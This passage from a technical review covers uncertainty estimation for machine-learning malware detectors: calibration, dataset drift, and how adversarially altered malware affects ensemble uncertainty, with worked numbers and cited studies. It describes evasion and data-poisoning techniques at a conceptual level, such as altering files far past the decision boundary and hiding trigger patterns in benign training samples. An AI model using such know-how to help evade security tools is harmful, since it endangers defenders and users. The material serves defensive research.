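If two files have $|a_1| > |a_2|$, dividing both by the same positive number $\tau$ gives $|a_1|/\tau > |a_2|/\tau$. Since $1/(1+e^{-u})$ rises with $u$, the first file still has the higher confidence. This holds for every pair of files, so their order stays the same, and a rule that rejects the least confident 10 percent rejects the same files as before. The verdicts also stay the same, because $a/\tau$ has the same sign as $a$. Ranking files by predictive entropy gives the same result, because entropy always falls as confidence rises.

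For example, two files with logits of 4 and 1 have probabilities of 0.982 and 0.731. A temperature of 2 lowers these to 0.881 and 0.622, but the verdict on the first file is still the more certain one.

However, scaling can change which verdicts a rule with a fixed cut-off accepts. A rule that requires a confidence of at least 0.9 accepts the verdict on the first file before scaling and rejects it afterwards. A cut-off of 0.9 after scaling has the same effect as a cut-off of 0.988 on the original probabilities, so the developer could have raised the cut-off instead of calibrating.

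*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that the same limit applies to any correction that preserves the order of the confidence scores. In its tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling clearly reduced calibration error. But rejection remained about as far from an ideal rule, which would reject every wrong verdict before any correct one. Averaging five networks brought rejection closest to that ideal.

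The proof doesn't cover detectors that also name the malware family, because with three or more classes a temperature can change how files rank by confidence. Suppose one file's top logit is 2 above each of the other two, and another file's is 1.2 above the second and 10 above the third. Their confidences are 0.787 and 0.769, but at a temperature of 2 they become 0.576 and 0.643.

Isotonic regression can also change how verdicts rank by confidence if the developer applies it to the probability of malware. For example, it may raise one file's score from 0.90 to 0.97 and lower another's from 0.05 to 0.04. The malicious verdict on the first file was less confident than the benign verdict on the second (0.90 against 0.95), but becomes more confident after the correction (0.97 against 0.96). A score can also cross 0.5, which changes the verdict.

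### Ensembles and combined models

Scaling each member's logit before averaging can change the order as well. The table shows three files in an ensemble of three networks.

| Members' logits | Average probability | Average at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.574 |
| 6, 0.5, −1 | 0.630 | 0.631 |
| 3, −1, −1 | 0.497 | 0.524 |

Before scaling, the ensemble is more confident about the first file than the second, but after scaling it is more confident about the second. The third file's verdict changes from benign to malicious. In the lower two rows, one member is very confident and the others are not. Scaling lowers the probabilities above 0.5 but raises those below 0.5 by more in total, so the average goes up.

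The order can also change when a developer calibrates different kinds of model separately and then averages their probabilities. If the developer averages first and then applies one temperature to the result, the order stays the same.

### When the share of malware changes

A detector's probabilities also depend on how common malware was in the data used to train or calibrate it. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign files is perfectly calibrated. Among 100 files given a probability of 0.9, 90 are malicious and 10 are benign. On a network with 80 benign files for every malicious one, there would be 80 times as many benign files with that score, or 800, for the same 90 malicious ones. The true probability that a file with that score is malicious is then 90/890, or about 0.10.

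In general, the correction multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by the change in the ratio of malicious to benign files:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{1/80}{1} = 0.1125$$

This assumes that only the mix of malicious and benign files has changed, and that each kind looks the same as before. New malware families break that assumption.

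Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because a probability above 0.5 stays above 0.5 at every temperature. The developer has to add a constant to the logit instead, in this case $-\ln 80$, or about −4.4. This changes which files are doubtful: a file with an original probability of 0.988 moves to 0.5 and would be among the first to be rejected, while a file originally at 0.5 gets a confident benign verdict.

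### Temperature scaling on Android apps from another source

Li and colleagues fitted temperatures on their Drebin validation apps and tested the detectors on the VirusShare apps. Accuracy stayed exactly the same, as the proof implies.

| Detector | Log-likelihood loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 5.52 → 1.65 | 0.35 → 0.31 | 0.359 → 0.363 |
| MultimodalNN | 4.05 → 1.45 | 0.29 → 0.25 | 0.306 → 0.303 |
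| DeepDroid | 3.44 → 2.09 | 0.42 → 0.39 | 0.463 → 0.460 |
| Droidetec | 2.22 → 1.66 | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.389 → 0.390 |

The improvement appears large in the first column and absent in the last. Both results can be right because the measures weight extreme mistakes differently. Suppose a network gives a malicious app a logit of −14, which means a probability of less than one in a million that the app is malicious and a log-likelihood loss of 20 bits. A temperature of 4 raises the probability to 0.03 and cuts the loss to 5 bits, but the squared error only falls from 1.00 to 0.94. The detector is still confidently wrong, and a rejection rule would still accept its verdict under most cut-offs.

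Even after scaling, all four detectors had a loss above 1 bit, so predicting 0.5 for every app would have scored better. The variational Bayesian version of DeepDrebin had a loss of 0.64 and a calibration error of 0.210.

The change in the proportion of malicious apps may account for some of the remaining error. The Drebin collection has about 7.6 benign apps for each malicious one, while the VirusShare set has 36 malicious apps for each benign one. If only this proportion had changed, an app with a calibrated probability of 0.1 of being malicious on Drebin would have a true probability of about 0.97 on VirusShare.

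Li and colleagues also reported a result they call unintuitive. When they discarded apps whose entropy exceeded a very low threshold, three of the four temperature-scaled detectors were almost 100 percent accurate on the remaining apps, but the plain networks were not. The fixed threshold probably explains much of this. At a temperature of 4, an app's entropy after scaling is below 0.3 bits only if its original probability was above about 0.99999 or below about 0.00001, so the scaled detector accepts far fewer apps than the plain network.

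Rounding may have contributed too. In common 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of any logit above about 17 rounds to exactly 1. The plain networks gave many apps an entropy of zero, so those apps could not be ranked against each other. Dividing the logits before applying the sigmoid can separate them again. Herzog and colleagues avoided such ties by calculating uncertainty directly from the logits where these were available, which requires no calibration.

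### Fewer accepted errors on Windows files

Yumlembam and colleagues reported a more encouraging result on EMBER, using a random split so that the test files resembled the training files. They combined LightGBM and a neural model with equal weight. In the calibrated versions, they applied isotonic regression to LightGBM and temperature scaling to the neural model before combining them. They rejected verdicts using a probability threshold, which they chose on validation data to balance the share of right verdicts accepted against the share of wrong verdicts rejected.

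The table shows the results on 310,000 test files, before and after calibration.

| Neural model | Accepted errors | All errors | Rejected files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 198 → 119 | 2,158 → 1,524 | 18,710 → 26,310 |
| Prior network | 261 → 170 | 3,590 → 4,149 | 12,490 → 15,659 |
| Ensemble of ten | 147 → 96 | 1,622 → 1,496 | 27,597 → 28,878 |

The fall from 147 to 96 accepted errors doesn't contradict the proof, because this experiment changed several things that the proof holds fixed. The system combined separately calibrated models, so both the order of the files and the verdicts could change. With the ensemble, missed malware fell from 1,190 files to 798 and false alarms rose from 432 to 698, so the verdicts did change. The threshold also changed, and the calibrated system rejected 1,281 more files.

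After calibration, the single network rejected 41 percent more files, which could explain much of the improvement. Calibrating the prior network increased its total errors, but fewer of them escaped rejection. Yumlembam and colleagues recommend calibration as standard practice. Their results support calibrating models before combining them, at least on familiar files, but a comparison at equal rejection rates would show how much of the benefit came from better scores.

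### Results on images, text and advertisements

Ovadia and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that calibration on past data becomes less reliable as the data changes. They fitted temperature scaling on undistorted validation images and tested the networks on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling kept calibration error low for mild distortions, but the error rose sharply for stronger ones. Ensembles of ten networks did best overall, and dropout also did better than temperature scaling. In a text experiment, they trained networks on ten newsgroup topics and tested them on ten others. Temperature scaling didn't noticeably raise uncertainty on the new topics.

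Their test on advertising data is closer to malware detection because it has two classes and many categorical features. The task was to predict whether someone would click on an advertisement, and the researchers simulated a shift by replacing categories with random ones. Here temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no calibration, possibly because the network was slightly underconfident on the validation data. The best temperature would then be below 1, which would make later mistakes more confident.

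More recent work on images refines these findings but doesn't contradict them. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared calibration methods on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of medical scanner. Ensembling helped with every calibration method, and calibrating the members before averaging worked better under shift than calibrating the average.

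Some of the newer methods that Roschewitz and colleagues tested give each input its own temperature. One sets the temperature by how far the input's internal values in the network lie from those of known examples. Unlike a single temperature for all inputs, this can change how files rank by confidence. If an unfamiliar file with a logit of 4 gets a temperature of 8, its confidence drops to 0.62, below the 0.73 of a familiar file with a logit of 1 and a temperature of 1. In principle, a rejection rule for new malware families needs this kind of reordering. In their tests, however, methods designed for shift did not necessarily improve calibration much more than simpler ones.

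For single networks, adding a few images unrelated to the task to the calibration data helped most. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for malware, and prior networks have the same problem there. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images. A company that lowers its detector's confidence to prepare for new malware may therefore send more familiar files to its analysts in the meantime.

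### Recalibrating with recent labels

The obvious remedy is to recalibrate as new labels arrive, which Ovadia and colleagues note is possible with enough independent labelled samples from the new data. But Li and colleagues and Yumlembam and colleagues both calibrated only once, on data set aside from the original collection, so their results don't show how well regular recalibration would work for malware.

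Herzog and colleagues ran the closest test, a monthly experiment in which they retrained detectors with new labels but reset the rejection threshold using unlabelled scores. The number of rejected apps stayed closer to the target when the threshold was based on the latest six months than when it was fixed or based on all earlier months. Resetting the threshold this way keeps the analysts' workload closer to the target but does not change the probabilities.

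They did not use the new labels to set the threshold because the labelled apps were the ones the detector was least sure about, so they did not represent the apps it would accept. A new temperature or isotonic curve fitted to those labels would have the same problem. If analysts label only files with probabilities near 0.5, they learn nothing from the labels about malware that the detector rates at 0.01. A company would need to label some files at random, including ones with confident verdicts.

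Labeling randomly chosen files is an inefficient way to find malware. Among 400 random files, about 40 are malicious if malware makes up 10 percent of files, but only about 5 if there are 80 benign files for each malicious one. Five malicious files might help to estimate the new share of malware, which determines the constant to add to the logit, but they are far too few to fit a detailed isotonic curve. Herzog and colleagues also point out that labels based on antivirus verdicts can change over time, so the most recent ones may be less reliable.

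Fitting a new temperature every month would also not have stopped DeepDrebin's uncertainty from getting worse at separating wrong verdicts from right ones during the test. Herzog and colleagues measured this separately for each month, and the result depends only on how the apps rank by uncertainty within the month, which a new temperature would not change.

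## Does uncertainty rise when malware is altered to evade detection?

New malware families can evade a detector by accident, but attackers alter malware with the detector in mind. The effect on uncertainty depends largely on how far the changes move the file past the boundary between malicious and benign. Moving it slightly past the boundary often raises uncertainty, but moving it further can make the detector label the file benign with as much confidence as it once labeled it malicious.

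### What the attacker knows and wants

Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector:

- An attacker who targets a *substitute model* can't see the detector, so they train a similar one and try to fool that, hoping that the real one will make the same mistake.
- An attacker who knows the detector has its features, weights and training data, and can aim at it directly.
- An attacker who also knows the uncertainty score wants a benign verdict that the rejection rule will accept.

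All of them have to keep the malware working, which limits what they can change.

### Confident mistakes on 1,100 altered apps

Li and colleagues tested their 24 Android detectors against an attacker with a substitute model, a version of DeepDrebin with slightly smaller layers. They started from the 1,112 malicious apps in the Drebin test set and produced 1,100 altered apps with each of two attacks. The stronger attack alters apps to push the substitute's score towards benign, and the weaker one, called mimicry, makes them resemble benign apps.

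The table lists some of the detectors and the share of malware each one caught. This share is the same as accuracy because the test contained no benign apps.

| Detector and version | Before the attack | Stronger attack | Weaker attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, plain | 96.09% | 0% | 66.09% |
| DeepDrebin, variational Bayesian | 96.27% | 0% | 69.91% |
| DeepDrebin, weighted ensemble | 96.00% | 0% | 64.64% |
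| MultimodalNN, plain | 97.82% | 0% | 87.64% |
| MultimodalNN, variational Bayesian | 96.82% | 0% | 89.64% |
| Droidetec, plain | 98.08% | 66.03% | 88.80% |
| Droidetec, ensemble | 99.18% | 80.87% | 96.17% |
| DeepDroid, plain | 91.55% | 85.45% | 86.09% |
| DeepDroid, weighted ensemble | 95.00% | 93.00% | 92.82% |

With all six methods, DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN missed every app altered by the stronger attack. Their calibration error was at least 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, because they gave these malicious apps almost no chance of being malware.

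The log-likelihood loss was 33.22 bits for every version except the temperature-scaled ones. A malicious app produces that loss when its malware probability is one in ten billion, which was probably the lowest value the calculation allowed. If ten ensemble members average one in ten billion, none can have given the app more than one in a billion. Predictive entropy is then below a hundred-millionth of a bit, and mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. No usable cut-off on either score would have rejected these verdicts.

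Temperature scaling reduced DeepDrebin's loss to 7.0 bits, which corresponds to a malware probability of about 0.8 percent and an entropy of about 0.07 bits. Most rejection rules would still have accepted the verdicts.

The detectors were less certain after the weaker attack. The plain DeepDrebin network missed 34 percent of the altered apps and had a Brier score of 0.317, so its squared error on the missed apps averaged at most 0.93, which corresponds to a malware probability of about 3 percent. The Bayesian version missed 30 percent and had a Brier score of 0.211, so its average was at most 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 16 percent. A rejection rule might therefore have caught some of the Bayesian version's mistakes, but Li and colleagues did not test one on the altered apps.

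DeepDroid and Droidetec held up better because they analyze an app's instructions and function calls, which the attack on DeepDrebin did not target. Their performance still dropped somewhat, since altering an app without breaking it can also change its code. Li and colleagues found no effective way to attack these two detectors or MultimodalNN directly, so the results show only how well an attack on DeepDrebin carries over to them. How they would perform against a direct attack is unknown.

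### How an attack removes disagreement

Because ensemble members share their training files, a change that lowers one member's malware score usually lowers the others' too, though by different amounts.

Suppose five members give a malicious app totals between 3 and 6, and each unit of change lowers a member's total by 0.8 to 1.2.

| Size of the change | Members' totals | Average probability | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
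|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −3, −1, 1, −0.5, 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 20 | −21, −16, −11, −17, −12 | under 0.00001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

A change of 5 moves the app close to the boundary, where some members still classify it as malware. The ensemble already classifies it as benign, but with enough uncertainty that a rejection rule would send it to an analyst. A change of 20 moves the app far into the region that every member classifies as benign. The members' totals now differ by more than before, but all the probabilities are close to zero, so the score no longer reflects the disagreement.

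If the same change instead lowered some members' totals and raised others', a larger change would increase the disagreement. This is more likely if the members rely on different evidence, as DeepDrebin and DeepDroid do. Under the stronger attack, the plain DeepDroid network caught 85 percent of the altered apps while DeepDrebin caught none. If DeepDrebin gave an app a malware probability of 0 and DeepDroid gave it 0.9, mutual information would be 0.76 bits. Li and colleagues didn't combine the two in one ensemble, and an attacker who knew about both could try to fool both.

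### Networks that push each other apart

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware for Free*. They argue that attackers look for the smallest change that produces a benign verdict, and that they must also keep the malware working, which limits their options further. Altered malware should therefore end up in regions with little training data, where epistemic uncertainty is high.

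They compared a plain network with Monte Carlo dropout, a variational Bayesian network, a deep ensemble, and a method called Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD). SVGD trains several networks together and discourages them from becoming alike. Each step updates the weights $\theta_i$ of network $i$ as follows:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}\ell(\theta_j) - \gamma\,\nabla_{\theta_j}k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\right]$$

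Here $\ell$ is the training loss, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $n$ is the number of networks. The function $k$ is close to 1 for networks with similar weights and falls towards 0 as their weights diverge. The part containing $\ell$ reduces training errors, while the part containing $\gamma$ pushes similar networks apart.

The Android detectors used Drebin's features and a dataset of about 135,000 benign and 15,000 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. Each method except the plain network made ten predictions per app. For the main attack, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues altered more than 4,600 real malicious apps under rules meant to keep them working and plausible. They also ran attacks that changed only the list of features, without producing a modified app.

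The table gives the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen altered app had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen benign one. Uncertainty is measured as predictive entropy for the plain network and mutual information for the others. Each cell shows the result at the lowest and highest limits on how much an app could be altered.

| Method | Small feature attack, limit 5 → 15 | Working apps, limit 30 → 90 | Large feature attack, limit 30 → 90 |
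|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 69.2 → 76.5 | 69.6 → 52.7 | 13.6 → 12.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.3 → 92.6 | 67.9 → 63.1 | 17.7 → 15.9 |
| Variational Bayesian | 85.5 → 98.4 | 76.6 → 74.7 | 18.6 → 16.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 97.3 → 99.2 | 93.8 → 89.2 | 74.5 → 54.3 |
| SVGD | 98.0 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 97.3 | 97.6 → 97.9 |

A figure of 50 is no better than chance. The 13.6 in the last column means the plain network was usually more certain about altered malware than about benign apps.

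SVGD did best in every test, scoring 97.3 on the working apps at the highest limit. As a rough estimate, if the uncertainty values followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught 90 percent of the altered apps would also flag about 7.5 percent of benign ones. For the deep ensemble, which scored 89.2, a cut-off that caught the same share would flag about 32 percent of benign apps.

The method also did best on altered PDF files, though less convincingly. It scored 82.1 at one limit, compared with 73.7 for the deep ensemble, and 92.6 to the ensemble's 76.2 at a slightly higher limit. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues report a similar pattern for 1,001 altered Windows programs that still worked.

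Training a detector on altered malware often makes it worse at classifying ordinary files, and this protection doesn't require that training. But SVGD caught slightly less unaltered Android malware than the plain network did, 91.7 percent compared with 93.1 percent, and it required training ten networks.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of uncertainty score doesn't explain the disagreement. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the probabilities were so close to zero that both predictive entropy and mutual information had to be negligible. In the Android tests, predictive entropy did almost as well as mutual information for SVGD, scoring 96.8 compared with 97.3 on the working apps at the highest limit.

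Attack strength explains much more. In the small feature attack, uncertainty on altered apps increased with the size of the change, as expected if the apps were approaching the boundary. In the large feature attack, uncertainty was very low for three methods, and the deep ensemble's result fell almost to chance. The attacks differ in more than size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size, but the results fit the explanation that apps first approach the boundary and then move far beyond it. For the methods that both groups tested, the results of the large feature attack largely agree with those of Li and colleagues.

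Having to keep the malware working probably limited the main attack by Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, since uncertainty stayed much higher on the working apps than in the feature attack with the same limits. But this requirement doesn't always make an attack weak. Li and colleagues also produced actual apps, using methods meant to preserve their function, and their stronger attack left no measurable uncertainty.

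The remaining difference is SVGD, which Li and colleagues did not test. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues attribute its success to more varied networks. They measured variety on the altered working apps by how far each network's prediction was from the average prediction. Averaged over the networks, this measure is mutual information again, so it confirms that the networks disagreed about these apps but isn't separate evidence for why they disagreed.

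SVGD's result in the large feature attack is also surprising, because it rose slightly as the limit increased. An attacker who knew all ten networks should have been able to use the extra freedom to lower their average malware probability, and uncertainty with it. The paper assumes an attacker who fully knows the target, but it describes the starting apps as ones that the base network had recognised, and doesn't make clear whether the researchers repeated the attack against each version. If they attacked only the base network, the test shows that SVGD resists an attack aimed at a different model.

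The ranking figures also don't show how many altered apps escaped detection. An altered app that the networks still classify as malicious, but with more uncertainty, improves the figures even though the attack failed. The figures don't show how much of the uncertainty came from the alteration either, because they compare altered malware with benign apps. Ordinary malware may already have higher uncertainty than benign apps because the training data contained nine benign apps for every malicious one.

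### Correcting doubtful verdicts

To decide which verdicts to reverse, *MalCertain* builds five groups of models related to the original detector: a variational Bayesian network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble, a weighted ensemble, and copies trained for different lengths of time. For each group, it calculates nine measures of how much the predictions vary. A separate classifier, the correction model, then learns from these measures which verdicts are likely to be wrong.

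The idea came from a test on unaltered malware from other collections. With the variational Bayesian method, the uncertainty measures were zero for roughly 75 percent of correct verdicts but only about 10 percent of incorrect ones.

Li, Xu and colleagues trained DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN on malware from two collections and trained the correction model on a third. They tested the system on two sets of 800 altered malicious apps. One set came from an attack on a basic neural network, and the other from an attack on a network trained on altered malware. Neither attack targeted the model being tested.

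The table shows the share of altered apps that each detector caught before and after correction. The ranges cover four types of correction model: a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree and a random forest.

| Detector | Apps made against | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | Basic network | 0% | 4.75–25.88% |
| MultimodalNN | Basic network | 0% | 2.13–94.38% |
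| DeepDrebin | Hardened network | 30.38% | 71.25–72.25% |
| MultimodalNN | Hardened network | 39.75% | 73.75–78.88% |

The abstract's figure of "up to 94.38%" is the best of the four results for MultimodalNN on the first set, and it came from the support vector machine. The random forest used the same uncertainty measures for the same apps but caught only 2.13%. The measures evidently contained a useful signal, but whether a correction model could use it depended heavily on the kind of model, which a security team would have to choose before seeing the attack.

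DeepDrebin's results on the first set are closer to those of Li and colleagues. Even the best correction model left three quarters of the altered apps with a benign verdict. The attack targeted a network with the same kind of features as DeepDrebin. MultimodalNN also uses other features, which may have left more disagreement among its versions, although these were also wrong with high confidence in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

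The results on the second set were much steadier, but some of the gain came from extra data. Adding the correction model's training apps to DeepDrebin's training set raised its detection rate from 30.38 to 63.88 percent. The correction model then raised the rate by about eight more percentage points, or by up to 15 when it reversed only benign verdicts.

Both sets contained only malware, so a system that reversed every benign verdict would have scored 100 percent. The correction model that scored 94.38 percent was more selective, since it also raised MultimodalNN's accuracy from 75.8 to 84.9 percent on a separate test with both benign and unaltered malicious apps. But the tests on altered malware can't measure how many false alarms the system would raise.

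### Attackers who target the uncertainty score

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes attackers who try to make the uncertainty estimate wrong, whether or not the prediction is correct. An *over-confidence attack* lowers uncertainty so that the system accepts a verdict it should have rejected. An *under-confidence attack* raises uncertainty so that people or other systems stop relying on the model.

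An over-confidence attack on a malware detector would get a malicious file past the rejection rule. An under-confidence attack could fill the analysts' queue with files whose verdicts look uncertain. If the security team then relaxed its cut-off to keep the queue manageable, more malware with uncertain verdicts would get through.

None of the three malware experiments included an attacker who targeted the uncertainty score. The altered apps used by Li and colleagues and in *MalCertain* came from attacks on other models' verdicts. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the detector's weights and training data but wants only a benign verdict. They say they don't claim uncertainty alone is a strong defence.

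With two classes, entropy and disagreement must both be low when the average malware probability is close to 0, so the attacker may not need a separate method to defeat the uncertainty score. An attacker who knows every member of an ensemble can aim for a very low average instead of stopping at the first benign verdict. The attack succeeds only if the malware still works after changes large enough to lower the average that far.

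### Would robust training protect the score?

A common defence against altered inputs is *adversarial training*, which includes them in the training data. At each step, the developer looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that causes the greatest loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{\delta}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

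Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, asked whether this also protects uncertainty estimates. Their theoretical argument starts with identical inputs, a share $z$ of which belong to class A. An ordinary classifier with unlimited data learns to output $z$. If an attacker can shift its output by $\beta$ in either direction, the best output after adversarial training is

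$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

For example, if $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the output falls from 0.9 to 0.74 and entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.83 bits. Adversarial training thus makes the classifier less confident, so an attacker has to change the output more to reach a given low uncertainty. The training also makes inputs harder to push towards the boundary, where uncertainty is highest.

The researchers tested 23 adversarially trained image classifiers. For each image, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could produce by slightly changing the pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average gap was between 15 and 40 percent of the maximum possible entropy. That range excludes the best-ranked model, whose result they considered unreliable because its design can hinder the type of attack they used. On ImageNet, the gap was between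 20 and 33 percent.

All 23 classifiers were robust models, so this experiment had no ordinary model for comparison. A test on image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, included both kinds. The average gap was 2.64 for the ordinary model and 0.25 for the robust one, and the maximum entropy was about 3.04. The two models had different architectures, which may account for part of the difference.

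Protection was weaker when the attacker disguised unfamiliar images as familiar ones. Before the attack, six robust classifiers gave higher entropy to an image from a new class than to a familiar one about 82 to 84 percent of the time. After the attack, five of them did so 64 to 68 percent of the time, and the sixth did so 35 percent of the time.

The finding would carry over to malware only if training covered the changes attackers make. The image experiments allowed only small changes to each pixel, but a malware author can make large changes as long as the program still works. Doan, Yang and colleagues argue in *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* (2023) that training on altered feature lists is enough, because every working altered program corresponds to some altered list. Their argument holds only if the changes allowed in training are as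 large as those in real attacks.

Doan, Yang and colleagues report that, on a collection of more than 20 million files, adversarially trained Bayesian networks were up to 15 percent more robust to stronger attacks. This suggests that adversarial training is practical for malware detection, but robust verdicts don't by themselves show that a rejection score is robust.

The attacker's remaining influence after training would also have to be small. As $\beta$ approaches 0.5 in the formula, the best output approaches 0.5 for every file. The detector would then resist over-confidence attacks only by being uncertain about every file, so a rejection rule could not use uncertainty to decide which verdicts to reject.

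The formula also assumes that attackers alter both classes, but makers of benign software have no reason to help an attacker. If only malicious files change, the same calculation gives a different best output for the probability of malware:

$$\alpha = z + \beta(1-z)$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the detector outputs 28 percent for a file with a 10 percent chance of being malware and 92 percent for one with a 90 percent chance. It becomes less confident in benign verdicts, where protection against evasion matters, but slightly more confident in malicious ones. The drawback would be more doubt about harmless files.

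Finally, the benefit would also have to hold when uncertainty is measured by disagreement between networks. Ledda and colleagues assume unlimited data in their proof, which removes epistemic uncertainty, and they measured the entropy of single networks in their experiments. They note that robust models with a suitable measure of epistemic uncertainty are hard to find.

*LiBRe* (2021), which studies images, warns that Bayesian uncertainty alone may be unreliable for spotting altered inputs. It therefore also trains the network to be uncertain about images with random changes, which doesn't require examples of any particular attack. For malware, though, random changes to a feature list could look quite different from changes chosen to resemble benign software. A network could learn to give high uncertainty for the random changes but still give low uncertainty for the chosen ones.

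## Can uncertainty tell a drifted file from an evasion sample?

A file with a doubtful verdict may belong to a new malware family, or someone may have altered it to fool the detector. An analyst would examine it in either case, but the next step depends on the cause. For a new family, the security team needs to label more of its files and retrain the detector. Retraining on an evasion sample may only teach the detector to recognise one alteration, so the team would do better to make the detector harder to fool, for instance with adversarial training or features that attackers can't easily change.

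Mistaking an attack for drift can also corrupt the training data. Security teams can keep a detector current by retraining it on the files that look most drifted, but attackers can upload files to the public services where those teams collect samples. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested an attacker who hides a pattern in harmless programs. These programs enter the training set with correct labels, so checking the labels wouldn't reveal the problem. The retrained detector learns to treat the pattern as a sign of benign software, and malware with the same pattern may then pass as benign.

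Drift and evasion aren't always distinct. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) counts attackers' adaptation to detectors among the causes of drift. A disguise that one attacker invents to get past a detector may become common in new malware. Two files can also have identical features even though one comes from a new family and the other is an altered copy of an old program, in which case no score calculated from those features can separate them.

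### Four files in a five-member ensemble

Suppose an ensemble of five networks examines four malicious files.

| File | Members' probabilities of malware | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known malware | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0 |
| New family | 0.95, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Altered, near the boundary | 0.45, 0.48, 0.5, 0.52, 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
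| Strongly altered | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is high for both the new family and the altered file, so it doesn't distinguish them. Mutual information does, because the members disagree about the new family but all score the altered file near the boundary. Any mutual information cut-off between 0.003 and 0.30 bits would separate the two.

Neither score helps with the strongly altered file, because the ensemble members would give it the same probabilities as a harmless program. A rejection rule would accept both verdicts, and nobody would investigate the malicious file.

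### Does the kind of uncertainty reveal the cause?

The two middle files suggest a simple rule that epistemic uncertainty indicates drift and aleatoric uncertainty indicates evasion. The reasoning is that a new family has no similar training files, while a slightly altered file mixes malicious and benign features.

But the members can also disagree about an altered file. In the earlier example of an app altered just enough to cross the boundary, mutual information was 0.27 bits, almost the same as for the new family here. In the Android tests by Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, altered apps tended to cause more disagreement than benign ones.

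Drift can also make the rule fail. Suppose a company releases a new kind of remote-support tool that requests the same permissions as spyware. All five members might give it a 0.5 probability of being malware. Entropy would then be high and mutual information zero, so the rule would classify a legitimate product as an attack. The rule would also miss a new malware family that all the members classify as benign with high confidence.

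Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, started from the opposite assumption, that adversarial images lie outside the region natural images occupy. A network would have seen nothing similar, so its epistemic uncertainty should be high. They tested this on a network that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, using 20 dropout passes per image. The last two columns of the table give the probability that an adversarial image had a higher score than a non-adversarial one. Some of the non-adversarial images had random noise added.

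| Attack | Images whose label changed | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Fast gradient | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Under the first two attacks, the network almost always had lower entropy on altered images than on unaltered ones, yet its passes tended to disagree more on the altered images. This can happen if many unaltered images are ambiguous. If every pass gives an unaltered image a 0.65 probability of showing a dog, the entropy is 0.93 bits and the mutual information is 0. If four passes give an altered image a probability of 0.99 and a fifth gives it 0.80, the entropy is only 0.28 bits, but the mutual information is 0.07 bits.

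These results contradict the idea that evasion mainly raises aleatoric uncertainty. But high mutual information isn't specific to evasion, because it also occurs on unfamiliar images that nobody has attacked. Smith and Gal blended pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels produced images unlike real digits, while blending the digits in a compressed representation produced plausible but ambiguous ones. Entropy was high for both, but mutual information peaked only for the averaged pixels. High mutual information therefore suggests that an image is unfamiliar, whatever the reason.

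Mutual information also missed many attacks. When Smith and Gal counted only the images that had fooled the network, its score for detecting the fast gradient attack fell to 0.50, no better than chance. They found nonsense images that the dropout network classified confidently. Combining several dropout networks trained from different starting points reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

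### Can entropy be split cleanly in two?

The rule also assumes that expected entropy and mutual information measure separate things. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues showed in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) that a small ensemble can't produce every combination of the two. For an ensemble of $T$ members, the restriction applies when expected entropy is below $1/T$ bits, which is 0.2 bits for five members.

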